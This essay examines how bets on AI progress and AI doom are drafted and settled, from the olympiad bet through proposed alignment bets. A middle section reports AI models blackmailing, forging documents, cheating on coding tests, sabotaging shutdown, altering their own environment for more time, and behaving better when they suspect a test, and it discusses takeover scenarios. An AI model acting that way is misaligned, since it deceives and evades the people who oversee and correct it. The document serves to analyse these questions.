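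Nobody paid much attention to the difference until early 2025, when traders on the same Manifold market wondered what would happen if someone gave the 2024 problems to o3-mini, OpenAI's new reasoning model. One argued that a gold-medal score would settle the bet, at least in spirit, if the model hadn't seen the problems before. Another answered that the result couldn't count because the model was built after the 2024 contest. A third worried that one of the bettors would eventually admit to losing under the literal terms but claim to have been right in spirit. Christiano then said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

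Christiano later explained that he would have given 10% instead of 8% if developers had until the end of December to attempt the 2025 problems, and much more if they could attempt any past contest at any time. Under the market's rules, an acknowledgment from either man could settle it, and Yudkowsky never clarified his version. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a late attempt, "we just weren't predicting the same event."

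Christiano's full criteria run to more than a thousand words. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it had to find the answers itself within the students' time limits, and it got no partial credit. "Built before the IMO" meant that the software was written, the computers existed, and someone had chosen the settings. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, though it could divide its computers among a hundred approaches and let an automatic rule choose. If the grading was truly uncertain, Christiano would settle the question at his own probability that the answers deserved a gold. He said several times that he doubted a given clause would matter.

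Some of these clauses had already mattered in July 2024, when a Google DeepMind system scored 28 points, one short of gold. A reader in the thread *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International* asked whether this result would have won a bet on silver, because the system had taken longer than students were allowed and seemed to have been given the answers it had to prove. The reader probably retracted the second complaint after others suggested that the system had generated candidate answers itself.

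Defining the hardest problem was more trouble than defining gold. The hardest is usually problem 6, but some problems that defeat nearly every student are routine for a computer, especially in geometry. Christiano's rule therefore used problem 6 by default, but switched to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. A reader pointed out that the rule could still pick a problem that is easy for a computer. Problem 3 of the 2005 contest, an inequality, has a one-line computer proof, given the right software. Christiano conceded that over four contests there might be a 10% chance of the rule picking such an inequality, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Together these give 5%, more than the 4% he had assigned to the whole prediction.

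The rule proved useful in 2024. DeepMind's system solved problem 6, a functional equation, but failed the combinatorics problems, including problem 3. The rule selected problem 3 because it was combinatorics, while functional equations are algebra. A simpler rule would have selected problem 6, and the dispute would have been about the time limit.

A gold medal had the opposite weakness, because an AI could win one without solving any problem that Christiano thought was out of reach. A former silver medalist who had served on the jury of a similar contest reviewed the 2015 problems for Christiano's readers. Of the first five problems, two were geometry, one was easy combinatorics, and two were equations of kinds that specialized programs handle well. An AI built from such programs might have scored 35 without coming close to solving problem 6.

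In commercial markets, the criteria matched the event even less closely. Kalshi's *IMOAI* contract depended on the outcomes of the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a separate competition for AI mathematics. A Polymarket contract, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, was supposed to pay if any AI won gold by the end of that year, but it named the same two competitions as its resolution source. Its trading volume was about a million dollars. In its last listed trades, "yes" cost 0.1 cents, although two companies had announced gold-medal results in July. Traders had evidently concluded that neither competition would recognize those results.

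### Five problems out of six

The companies were Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. The IMO's graders marked Google's answers, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios, 2025) explains that OpenAI hadn't officially entered. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its answers instead.

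The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the companies hadn't disclosed beforehand. He compared them to the results of a school team whose leader can give the students more time, let them work together, submit only their best answers, or quietly withdraw if they do badly. Christiano had anticipated most of these problems in his criteria, and the doubts about OpenAI's entry mattered less for the bet because Google's had been officially graded. The Manifold market resolved to yes, Christiano confirmed the result, and Yudkowsky won his bit.

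The claim about the hardest problem favored Christiano instead. His rule selected Problem 6 because it was combinatorics, and no AI solved it, so his 4% looks good. But he won nothing, because he had invited Yudkowsky to bet on that claim too and Yudkowsky never gave a number. For this reason, Mowshowitz thought the overall result was not very clear-cut. A year later, in July 2026, an AI got full marks for the first time, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026). ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) credits a Huawei system with a perfect score as well.

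Before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* called medals "a fickle metric," since the cutoff depends on which problems humans find hard. After AI models won gold, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) assessed the result using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The models solved five problems rated between 5 and 25 but not the sixth, rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal." Only one other contest since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below. By May 2025 a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The contest had no problems in the range where a solution would have been news. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because the models solved all five with a single submission each and no logical gaps.

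This is a good argument about what people learned in July 2025, but the bet was about forecasts from 2021. Evidence accumulated gradually over those four years. One series of forecasts that Mowshowitz reproduces put the median date for an AI gold at 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. An event can be unsurprising in the week it happens and still count against someone who once gave it an 8% chance. Christiano said shortly before the contest that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

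The more serious weakness is that a whole bit depended on one exam. Both companies scored exactly the minimum for gold. If the fifth problem had been a little harder for machines and no harder for students, Christiano would have won his 0.13 bit, even though the AI systems and the two theories of AI progress behind the bet would have been the same. One of his readers wrote after the bet resolved that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were."

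### Which doom

Bets on AI doom have no equivalent of the official problems and cutoff that an olympiad has. People also use different definitions of doom, and some cases that both sides take seriously count as doom under one definition but not another.

| What happens | Extinction caused by AI | No humans on Earth's surface | Permanent loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
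| An AI rules for good but leaves billions alive | No | No | Yes |
| An AI takes over and a few thousand people survive in the open | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone moves off Earth and humans stay in charge | No | Yes | No |
| Someone uses an AI they control to kill everyone, themselves included | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will permanently take control by 2040, and that it would kill everyone in a quarter of those cases. Their probability of extinction through takeover is then 15%. If they think of their probability of doom as 60%, they might accept a bet on extinction that breaks even at 40%, even though their own beliefs imply that they would lose money on average. Their warnings could also come true and they could still lose, if the AI that took over found it convenient to keep people alive. Yudkowsky knowingly took that risk in 2017.

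A bet on loss of control would be closer to what many pessimists fear, and some people would survive to settle it. But a judge would have to decide that humans had lost control permanently. That loss can be gradual, as companies and governments hand over more decisions without any single step looking final. Two honest judges could disagree for years about whether humans could still take those decisions back. If an AI had taken over, it might also influence the judge.

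A bet on a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is easier to settle than a bet on extinction, because the event would be easy to recognize and would leave plenty of people to pay. But someone who expects an AI to wait until it can kill everyone at once doesn't expect a smaller catastrophe first, so they could collect on this bet only in cases they consider unlikely.

### One of the bettors as judge

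Karnofsky and Caplan avoided the word "doom" by betting on the size of the world economy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if there is any year through 2044 in which world output, adjusted for inflation, was plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums are adjusted for inflation, and nobody pays until the result is clear, so the odds are much easier to interpret than those of a prepaid bet. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is 1,000/6,000, or about 17%, assuming a dollar is worth as much to him in a transformed economy as in an ordinary one.

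For output to quadruple in twenty years, it would have to grow about 7.2% a year. At 3% a year, it would grow by a factor of only 1.8. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period in history, so a win would mean something extraordinary had happened.

A win for Karnofsky wouldn't show what had happened. He wanted to capture the idea that things will get "extremely crazy (due to AI)," but the winning condition doesn't mention AI, so nobody will have to argue about the cause. A nuclear war that halved world output would win him the bet, and so would an economic boom in which everyone prospered. Caplan has even promised to count production that official statistics might leave out, such as autonomous AIs building things in outer space for their own purposes. If those AIs were misaligned but left humans alone, Karnofsky could win on growth while most people on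 Earth noticed no improvement.

Caplan will decide all this himself. He must judge what output "conceptually" was, not what the statistics report, so he might have to decide whether the economy had grown by a factor of 3.9 or 4.1. He says he is humbled by the trust and will try to deserve it, but he also has a long winning streak to protect. Karnofsky has some protection, because he needs only a *plausible* case, and Caplan's reputation would suffer if he denied an obvious one. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled, nobody owes anything, but one of three people Caplan has named will still declare a winner.

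Christiano was in a similar position in the olympiad bet, since he had written the criteria and his ruling could settle the market. The arrangement worked because he ruled against himself, which left little to dispute. A ruling in his own favor on a borderline score would have been harder to accept, however careful it was. Naming an outsider in advance, as Kokotajlo did for his bet on AGI, avoids that problem if both sides trust the outsider and the outsider is still willing to judge years later.

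### An event whose cause stays in dispute

In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that bioterror or "bioerror" (an accident with the same effect) would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker later bet against him on Long Bets. Countries reported more than a million deaths from COVID-19 in the second half of 2020 alone, so the number of casualties is not in question. Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory, but not if it passed to people from animals with no laboratory involved.

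The deadline has therefore passed without enough facts to make the winner obvious. US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions about the origin, several with low confidence. A World Health Organization advisory group reported in 2025 that the available evidence favored an animal origin, but said it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not shared. Anyone who awards the bet to either man has to take a position on that dispute.

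Better drafting could have produced a winner, but both options had drawbacks. The terms could have made Pinker the winner unless a named body blamed a laboratory by a set date, but then Rees would have been betting partly on investigators and on China's openness. Or the terms could have covered any pandemic, as Karnofsky's bet covers any economic collapse, but Pinker might well have declined to bet that no natural pandemic would occur.

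A bet on an AI catastrophe short of extinction could run into the same problem. If a pathogen killed a billion people, and investigators found that one of its makers had used a chatbot, the optimist could say that the maker would have succeeded without the chatbot. Under a compromise based on Christiano's rule for uncertain grading, the judge would divide the stakes according to the probability that AI was responsible. A judge who estimated 40% would give the pessimist 40% of the money, but both sides would have to accept the judge's estimate of the thing they disagreed about.

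## Why alignment difficulty lacks an agreed test

The olympiad bet could be settled because graders could mark the AI's answers. An AI that solves five problems has shown that it can solve them, even if nobody understands how it works. Alignment has no comparable test, because "alignment is hard" is a claim about AIs that nobody has built, and the people who make it also hold that good behavior by weaker AIs is poor evidence about stronger ones.

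### Tested before, needed after

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can safely test their methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, because people would survive a failure. Once an AI is capable of these things, the methods have to work on the first try. They think having several superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) police one another wouldn't help, because that scheme would also have to work the first time.

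One analogy for testing an AI's alignment before it gains power is testing a coworker, Bob, before making him the dictator of your country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the job. Nothing he can do in the town resembles ordering the army to intimidate parliament, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of how he would act as dictator.

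One way to build a better test might be to convince an AI that it has a weapon when it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI this trick can fool is less capable than the one that matters, and that being told about a weapon is noticeably different from building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers might instead study an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they grow more capable or design their successors. Nobody could have tested that theory in the conditions where it has to hold.

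Yudkowsky and Soares use Newtonian mechanics as an example of a well-tested theory that fails. Suppose aliens had promised Earth great wealth if it completed an interstellar delivery and destruction if it failed, and physicists who had just discovered Newton's laws asked to launch. They would have had an enormous record of correct predictions and only a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The delivery would still have failed, because Newton's laws are inaccurate at speeds close to that of light. The example shows that success in one range doesn't guarantee success in another, but it doesn't show how often extrapolation fails. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time, but they credit this to robust tools and strong theories, which they say AI lacks.

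The argument makes it hard to write a bet that an optimist can win convincingly. Suppose an optimist gives the next leading model a 95% chance of passing a set of safety tests, and a pessimist gives it 90%, since a weak AI has little to gain by misbehaving. A pass is only 1.06 times as likely on the optimist's view as on the pessimist's (95/90). Ten independent passes in a row would favor the optimist by a factor of about 1.7, while a single failure would favor the pessimist by a factor of 2 (10/5).

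### Whether gradual progress gives more tries

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who now run Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all valuable work, reject the sharp line between before and after in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time in the same middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. In their account, language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, watched what went wrong and patched it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, also objects to the sharp distinction in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review of the same book, argues that continuous progress would give humanity more than one shot.

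In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, agrees with Collier that going slowly helps, but says it doesn't give developers more tries. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and there was time for only one mission to deflect it, everything engineers had learned about spacecraft would be relevant, but they couldn't try again if the mission failed. Developers might likewise learn something from an AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

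Collier replied in the comments that a superintelligence might not be strong enough either. Taking over the world could depend on slow laboratory experiments that intelligence alone can't replace, and on how people and other AIs respond. She thinks there may be a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outperform human experts but still can't defeat humanity. She also said she would have agreed with a book that claimed only that the chance of death was unacceptably high.

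Harms is right that, if AIs keep improving, there will be a first one that could win, however slowly it arrives. But Barnett and Collier are mostly concerned with how much developers will have learned by then, which depends on the pace. A team that has just aligned a slightly weaker AI has to extrapolate less than one whose last success was a chatbot. The post *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* takes the middle position that experiments with the strongest available AIs are informative but leave some questions open. The main disagreement is over how much a smaller gap in capability between one AI and the next helps, and neither Harms nor Collier proposes a way to measure that.

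### Six incidents and two explanations

Since nobody can observe the AIs they disagree about, both sides argue about the ones that exist. Another page of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists six kinds of incident:

- In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and blackmailed, forged legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
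- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models chose to kill a person rather than undergo an update, or at least acted this out.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks, for instance by returning the values a test expected instead of solving the problem. One user reported that it apologized when caught and then cheated in less obvious places.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler."
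- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. On this theory, training gives AIs strange motives that usually lead to helpful behavior but lead to other behavior under unusual conditions. Their most interesting evidence is that chatbots feed vulnerable people's delusions, even though the same chatbots will readily explain, when asked in the abstract, that doing so is harmful. Evidently, knowing what its makers want isn't enough to make an AI act that way. But they also call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies repeatedly train them to sound friendly and nobody knows how much they will resemble a superintelligence.

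Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same list. They argue that all six behaviors are human, since Hitler was a person too, and that the behaviors are rare. They think the theory most naturally predicts AIs plotting to kill everyone, but millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and almost nobody catches one doing this. A colleague who brings in homemade cookies could be planning to poison everyone, but that possibility is no reason for suspicion without specific evidence. Their main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easy it would be to make today's language models act friendly, and then declared each new finding compatible with the theory. Collier similarly calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence." She notes that Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he thought programmers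 would design AIs by hand.

S.K., a LessWrong user, answered the Mechanize essay almost paragraph by paragraph. Some AI behavior doesn't look human to S.K., such as that of a GPT-4o persona that was obsessed with spirals and had users post about them on Reddit. S.K. also disputes the essay's claim that AIs act strangely mainly when someone is trying to trick them. According to S.K., Grok's outburst came after an xAI employee told it not to shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler. S.K. explains the absence of AI plots by arguing that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying.

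In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, Tristan Katz defended the book's conclusion but called alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences could also be a disaster. That seems right, but as Yarrow Bouchard answered, this is a different argument from the book's. Another reader thought the demand for evidence was unfair, because some dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable AIs, and when researchers produce it in a weaker one, critics call the setup artificial.

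Harms comes closest to supplying the missing forecast. In a reply to another critic, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, he says the signs to expect now are local attempts to gain resources or avoid shutdown. He cites an automated research system from the company Sakana that altered its own environment to get more time. When an AI first thinks of taking over without prompting, he expects the thought to sound well-meaning, like a plan to reach more people in order to help them. This prediction is hard to score because a harmless AI might write the same thing. Harms also says he wouldn't believe language models were aligned even if every test looked fine.

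The incidents do count against the view that making AIs nice is easy. But Barnett and colleagues claim that developers can fix problems as they appear, so they would expect to see incidents followed by patches. Their own label is no better as a test, because an AI trained on human writing would probably misbehave in human-sounding ways whatever its motives were, and nearly every misbehavior has a human precedent, even an obsession with spirals. Neither the supplement nor the essay gives a number, such as a rate of incidents that would have been too low for one theory or too high for the other.

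### A bet that a known failure will persist

The simplest way to get such a number is to name a failure and a date. Blackmail is a good candidate because Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* provides a baseline. The paper tested 16 models from several companies in simulated situations where the models could pursue their goals only by doing harm. In the scenario with a published comparison of models, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 96% of the time. A bet could pay the pessimist if, at the end of 2027, any of the three most widely used models still blackmails in more than 5% of runs. An outside evaluator would write the scenarios and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train on them.

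Barnett would presumably expect the rate to be below 5%, but a pessimist might too. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying there's a "decent chance" that companies will eventually get AI-induced psychosis under control with patches that push the weirdness out of view. A pessimist who expects companies to do the same with blackmail has no reason to take the other side of this bet or to change their mind when the rate falls.

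Later developments in the blackmail case fit both accounts. In May 2026, Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* reported that Anthropic now attributes the behavior primarily to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic's researchers also described their attempts to correct it. An optimist can see this as ordinary engineering, in which developers find the cause of a problem and address it. A pessimist can answer that the company had instilled a motive it didn't want, took a year to publish an explanation, and has worked on the one failure it happened to be looking for.

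The choice of scenario could also decide the bet. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (its published report on the model's abilities and risks), which described extreme actions such as blackmail as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final version. This can be true even though the same model had the 96% rate, because the rate depends on how few other options the scenario leaves. An evaluator could make a pessimist lose a bet they would otherwise have won by writing scenarios that left the model slightly more options.

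A model's awareness of being tested is harder to deal with. Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, reproduces a summary by the experimenters, who asked Claude whether it thought each scenario was real. It blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real, and 6.5% when it concluded that it was an evaluation. Suppose those two rates never change, but the share of scenarios that the model takes for tests rises from 20% to 90%. The overall rate falls from

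0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 6.5% ≈ 45%

to

0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 6.5% ≈ 11%.

The measured blackmail rate has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, although the model is just as likely as before to blackmail someone when it thinks the situation is real. A judge could count only the runs in which the model seems to think the situation is real, but would then have to trust the model's own reports of whether it suspects a test.

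### A bet that fixes carry over to larger models

A second bet could test more directly whether methods that work on weak models also work on strong ones. If researchers found training methods that sharply reduced ten measurable failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy, someone could apply the best method for each failure to a leading model. The optimist would win if at least seven of the ten failures fell by half or more.

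Barnett should like this bet, since he believes developers have carried improvements from one generation of models to the next for years. A pessimist would object that the methods dealt only with failures researchers already knew how to measure, in models too small to be dangerous. But a pessimist could still expect seven fixes to carry over, because the leading model is also too weak to defeat humanity. The camps also overlap. Collier agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that techniques that worked on a relatively tiny model from 2023 shouldn't be expected to scale to more capable, autonomous systems.

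A series of models would be more informative than a single large one. If nine fixes worked on a model ten times as large as the original, seven at a hundred times, and four at a thousand, Barnett would have to explain why the decline wouldn't continue. If nine worked at every size, pessimists could no longer appeal to scale alone. They would have to argue that what matters is whether an AI has a real chance of winning, which no model in the series would have had.

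Only the companies can run this experiment on their best models, so an independent judge would need unusual access, including permission to retrain the model. If a company has already trained its model against sycophancy, there may be almost none left for the new method to reduce. A fair comparison would need a copy of the model from before that training, which an outsider can't get without the company's help.

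Test awareness would bias the result in the optimist's favor. If larger models are better at recognizing tests, a fix could appear to work better on them than it really does. The fix might even consist of teaching the model what a test looks like. Harms thinks that training an AI to respond correctly when it knows it's being tested isn't much better than training it to say it would never kill anyone. The evaluator could reduce this problem by measuring failures in records of ordinary use, but only for failures that ordinary users run into, which include sycophancy but probably not elaborate deception.

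### A bet that someone will find hidden goals

The third candidate is closest to what pessimists fear. It would pay them if, by a set date, researchers showed that a model already in public use had been secretly pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. Pessimists may still be reluctant to take the bet, because they tend to think nobody understands AIs well enough to find such a goal. Harms cites a prediction market that gave only a 21% chance that anyone would fully interpret GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by 2028.

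Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure that some leading model has a hidden goal, but thinks researchers would have only a 10% chance of exposing it in time. The pessimist would then give a 9% chance that researchers expose a hidden goal in time. An optimist who puts the chance of a hidden goal at 15%, but trusts the researchers' tools enough to give them a 60% chance of finding it, also arrives at 9%. The two disagree sharply about how likely a hidden goal is and how well the tools work, but they have no reason to bet against each other on whether researchers will expose one, because they give it the same odds.

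If researchers found a hidden misaligned goal in a model, optimists and pessimists would probably disagree about what it meant. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes safeguards that would let developers catch and correct a misaligned model even if they can't solve alignment. Someone who favors that plan could regard the discovery as proof that the safeguards work, while a pessimist would ask how many other goals the researchers had missed. If researchers found nothing, the two sides would disagree about whether the model had no such goal or the goal was well hidden.

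The judge would also have to distinguish a goal from a mistake. Palisade Research, a group that tests AIs for dangerous behavior, reported that a model had sabotaged its shutdown mechanism. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, investigated and concluded that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do. The judge could require whoever reported the goal to use it to predict the model's behavior in several new situations. A panel chosen by both bettors would pick the situations and check the predictions. The predictions should fail if the model was only confused, but they might also fail if it had a real goal and hid it during the test.

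Companies could affect the outcome without meaning to. If a company finds a hidden goal before release and trains it away, the released model no longer has the goal, or no longer shows it, and the optimist doesn't lose the bet. The optimist is even less likely to lose if the company never looks. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Claude appears so often in their list because Anthropic sets up the relevant experiments, while other companies barely check. The outcome of a bet on discoveries therefore depends partly on how hard companies look and whether they publish what they find.

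### Asking the researchers instead

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms offered a bet on alignment that avoids testing an AI at all. Collier had written that present techniques do a reasonably good job of preventing overt hostility of the kind that made Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot notorious in 2023, and that it was well known that solutions for present systems exist. Harms replied that it is not well known that anyone has solved alignment for present language models, and said he was happy to bet and survey some alignment researchers. Collier answered several of his arguments in the comments but didn't take up the bet. (Grilo, under the Mechanize essay, renewed an offer to bet up to $10,000 on AI risk, but his offer was against short AI timelines or what people think they imply.)

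A survey would be cheap and give an answer within weeks, but it might not settle the dispute between Collier and Harms, who weren't quite making opposite claims. She was talking about overt hostility, which she says ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users almost never encounter. He also counts cheating on coding tests and feeding delusions as alignment failures, so most researchers could agree with both of them. The result might also depend on who is surveyed, since alignment researchers are probably more likely than other AI researchers to consider alignment unsolved. Even a unanimous answer would cover only present models, which Harms thinks look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm.

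## How much near-term questions can settle

Because alignment has no agreed test, people look for an earlier event to bet on instead. It can stand in for doom only if pessimists and optimists give it different probabilities. Suppose an observer finds two views of AI equally credible, and an event has a 30% chance on the first view and 20% on the second. The rule for updating is

odds afterward = odds before × (probability on the first view / probability on the second).

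If the event happens, the odds move from 1:1 to 3:2, so the observer now gives the first view a 60% probability. If it doesn't, the odds move to 70:80, or 7:8, which lowers the first view's probability to about 47%. An event with a 30% chance under both views leaves the odds at 1:1, however dramatic it is.

One question like this settles very little. If the first view is right, the observer would need about eighty independent questions like it to expect to favor that view by ten to one. Their estimate of the probability of doom would also move slowly. If the first view puts doom at 80% and the second at 1%, the observer's estimate starts at about 41% and rises only to 48% after the event.

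### The search for bets in 2021

In 2021 Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. He was frustrated by an argument about whether AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3 had surprised people who expected gradual progress. Yudkowsky held that they had. Christiano said that neither had surprised him much, and that nobody could tell who had been surprised unless both sides wrote down their predictions beforehand. He hoped for a better version of the discussion in five years.

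He also listed the areas where he expected to forecast better:

- Yudkowsky expected measurable trends to break too often, and misjudged which fields were prone to surprises.
- He was not confident enough that nearly all AI profits would come from areas that had been almost as profitable in recent years.
- He underestimated how steadily spending on AI, and the size of the labs and the field, would keep growing.
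- He overestimated DeepMind's lead over everyone else.
- He expected powerful AI too soon.

Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano mostly expected the same near future. He described his own view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as "things continue smoothly until their smooth growth ends the world smoothly." Both would predict the next few years by extending straight lines on graphs. They also followed different subjects, and Yudkowsky had never tried to become an expert on topics such as investment in Intel. He suggested that Christiano publish his forecasts for the next five years and take credit if they came true.

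Christiano didn't think this would work, because his predictions all felt boring and a list of them would mean little without someone else's numbers beside it. He wanted to collect five surprising events to which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance and he gave 5%. If none of the five happened, the odds would shift toward Christiano by a factor of (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4. If exactly one happened, they would shift toward Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2. Five such questions would therefore have been worth asking if the two could have found them, but Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard to find even one event that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%.

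Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a testable disagreement about romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves anywhere. But he worried that some lightly regulated niche might bring in $10 billion with existing self-driving technology, and he wouldn't have been surprised to hear that chatbots had already passed $1 billion in China. Neither man gave a probability, so nobody can score their forecasts. They hardly disagreed about machine translation. Christiano's forecast was about revenue, and although Yudkowsky's view allowed for sudden jumps in the number of users, he doubted that anyone could charge much for it.

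Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding bets partly because they wanted to measure different things. Christiano was happy to forecast revenue, scores on any benchmark, or a language model's average error in predicting text, which had fallen smoothly for years. Yudkowsky cared about milestones, such as the point at which GPT-3 became useful without retraining, but he admitted that such milestones are hard to define in advance and poorly suited to bets. Average error can fall smoothly while milestones arrive suddenly, so each man could keep being right about his own measure. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view deserved less credit because it yielded so few near-term forecasts. They ended up with the olympiad bet and an unfinished proposal about economic growth.

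### A growth bet that pays just before the end

The growth proposal began when Yudkowsky named things he thought likelier if Christiano was right, including average programmers earning $10 million a year and the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano wouldn't defend the prediction about programmers. On growth, he gave more than a 25% chance that the economy would grow by over 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, which would make it at least 46% larger. For this to count, both men would have to find the accounting plausible and feel that the growth came from automation rather than, say, recovery from a pandemic.

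Yudkowsky expects AI to have little effect on world output until it can bypass the human economy altogether, so on his view there may never be four years of fast growth. The difficulty was that he could win the bet before 2045 only once the end looked too close for four such years to fit in. Christiano's example of such a sign was a year of 50% growth straight after a year of less than 10%. He called it "kind of unsatisfying" to pay out right before the end on somewhat arbitrary conditions. A later deadline would have raised Christiano's own probability but made Yudkowsky wait longer to win.

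If 2045 arrives with no boom and no doom, Christiano's event will have failed to occur, but not in the way Yudkowsky predicts. That result also wouldn't change an observer's view much. Yudkowsky gave no number, but suppose he had given the event a 5% chance, compared with Christiano's 25%. A boom would then favor Christiano by 5 to 1 (25/5), while its absence would favor Yudkowsky by only about 1.3 to 1 (95/75). On these numbers, both men would expect no boom, which is the weaker evidence, and nobody would have it for more than two decades.

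### Two months of looking for better questions

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used moderators, hourly pay and 22 participants to try what Christiano and Yudkowsky had improvised in chat rooms and comment threads. The method, called adversarial collaboration, asks people who disagree to work together to find evidence that would shift their views. Eleven participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the study.

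The participants forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" due to AI by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population under a million or world output under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum, held video calls in pairs every two weeks and practiced summarizing each other's views, which both groups did well.

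The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the growing attention to AI risk among governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, not anything a skeptic had said. Other adversarial collaborations seem to change more minds than this one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated.

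The participants and organizers also came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Participants then forecast the 33 most promising, usually spending ten minutes on each. They estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes, and the researchers used these to work out the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no. Four questions got about an hour each. The table gives the median answers to six questions.

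| By 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned, skeptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes, if no | Skeptics' risk if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
| The computing needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 23% | 0.3%, 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
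| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
| US growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
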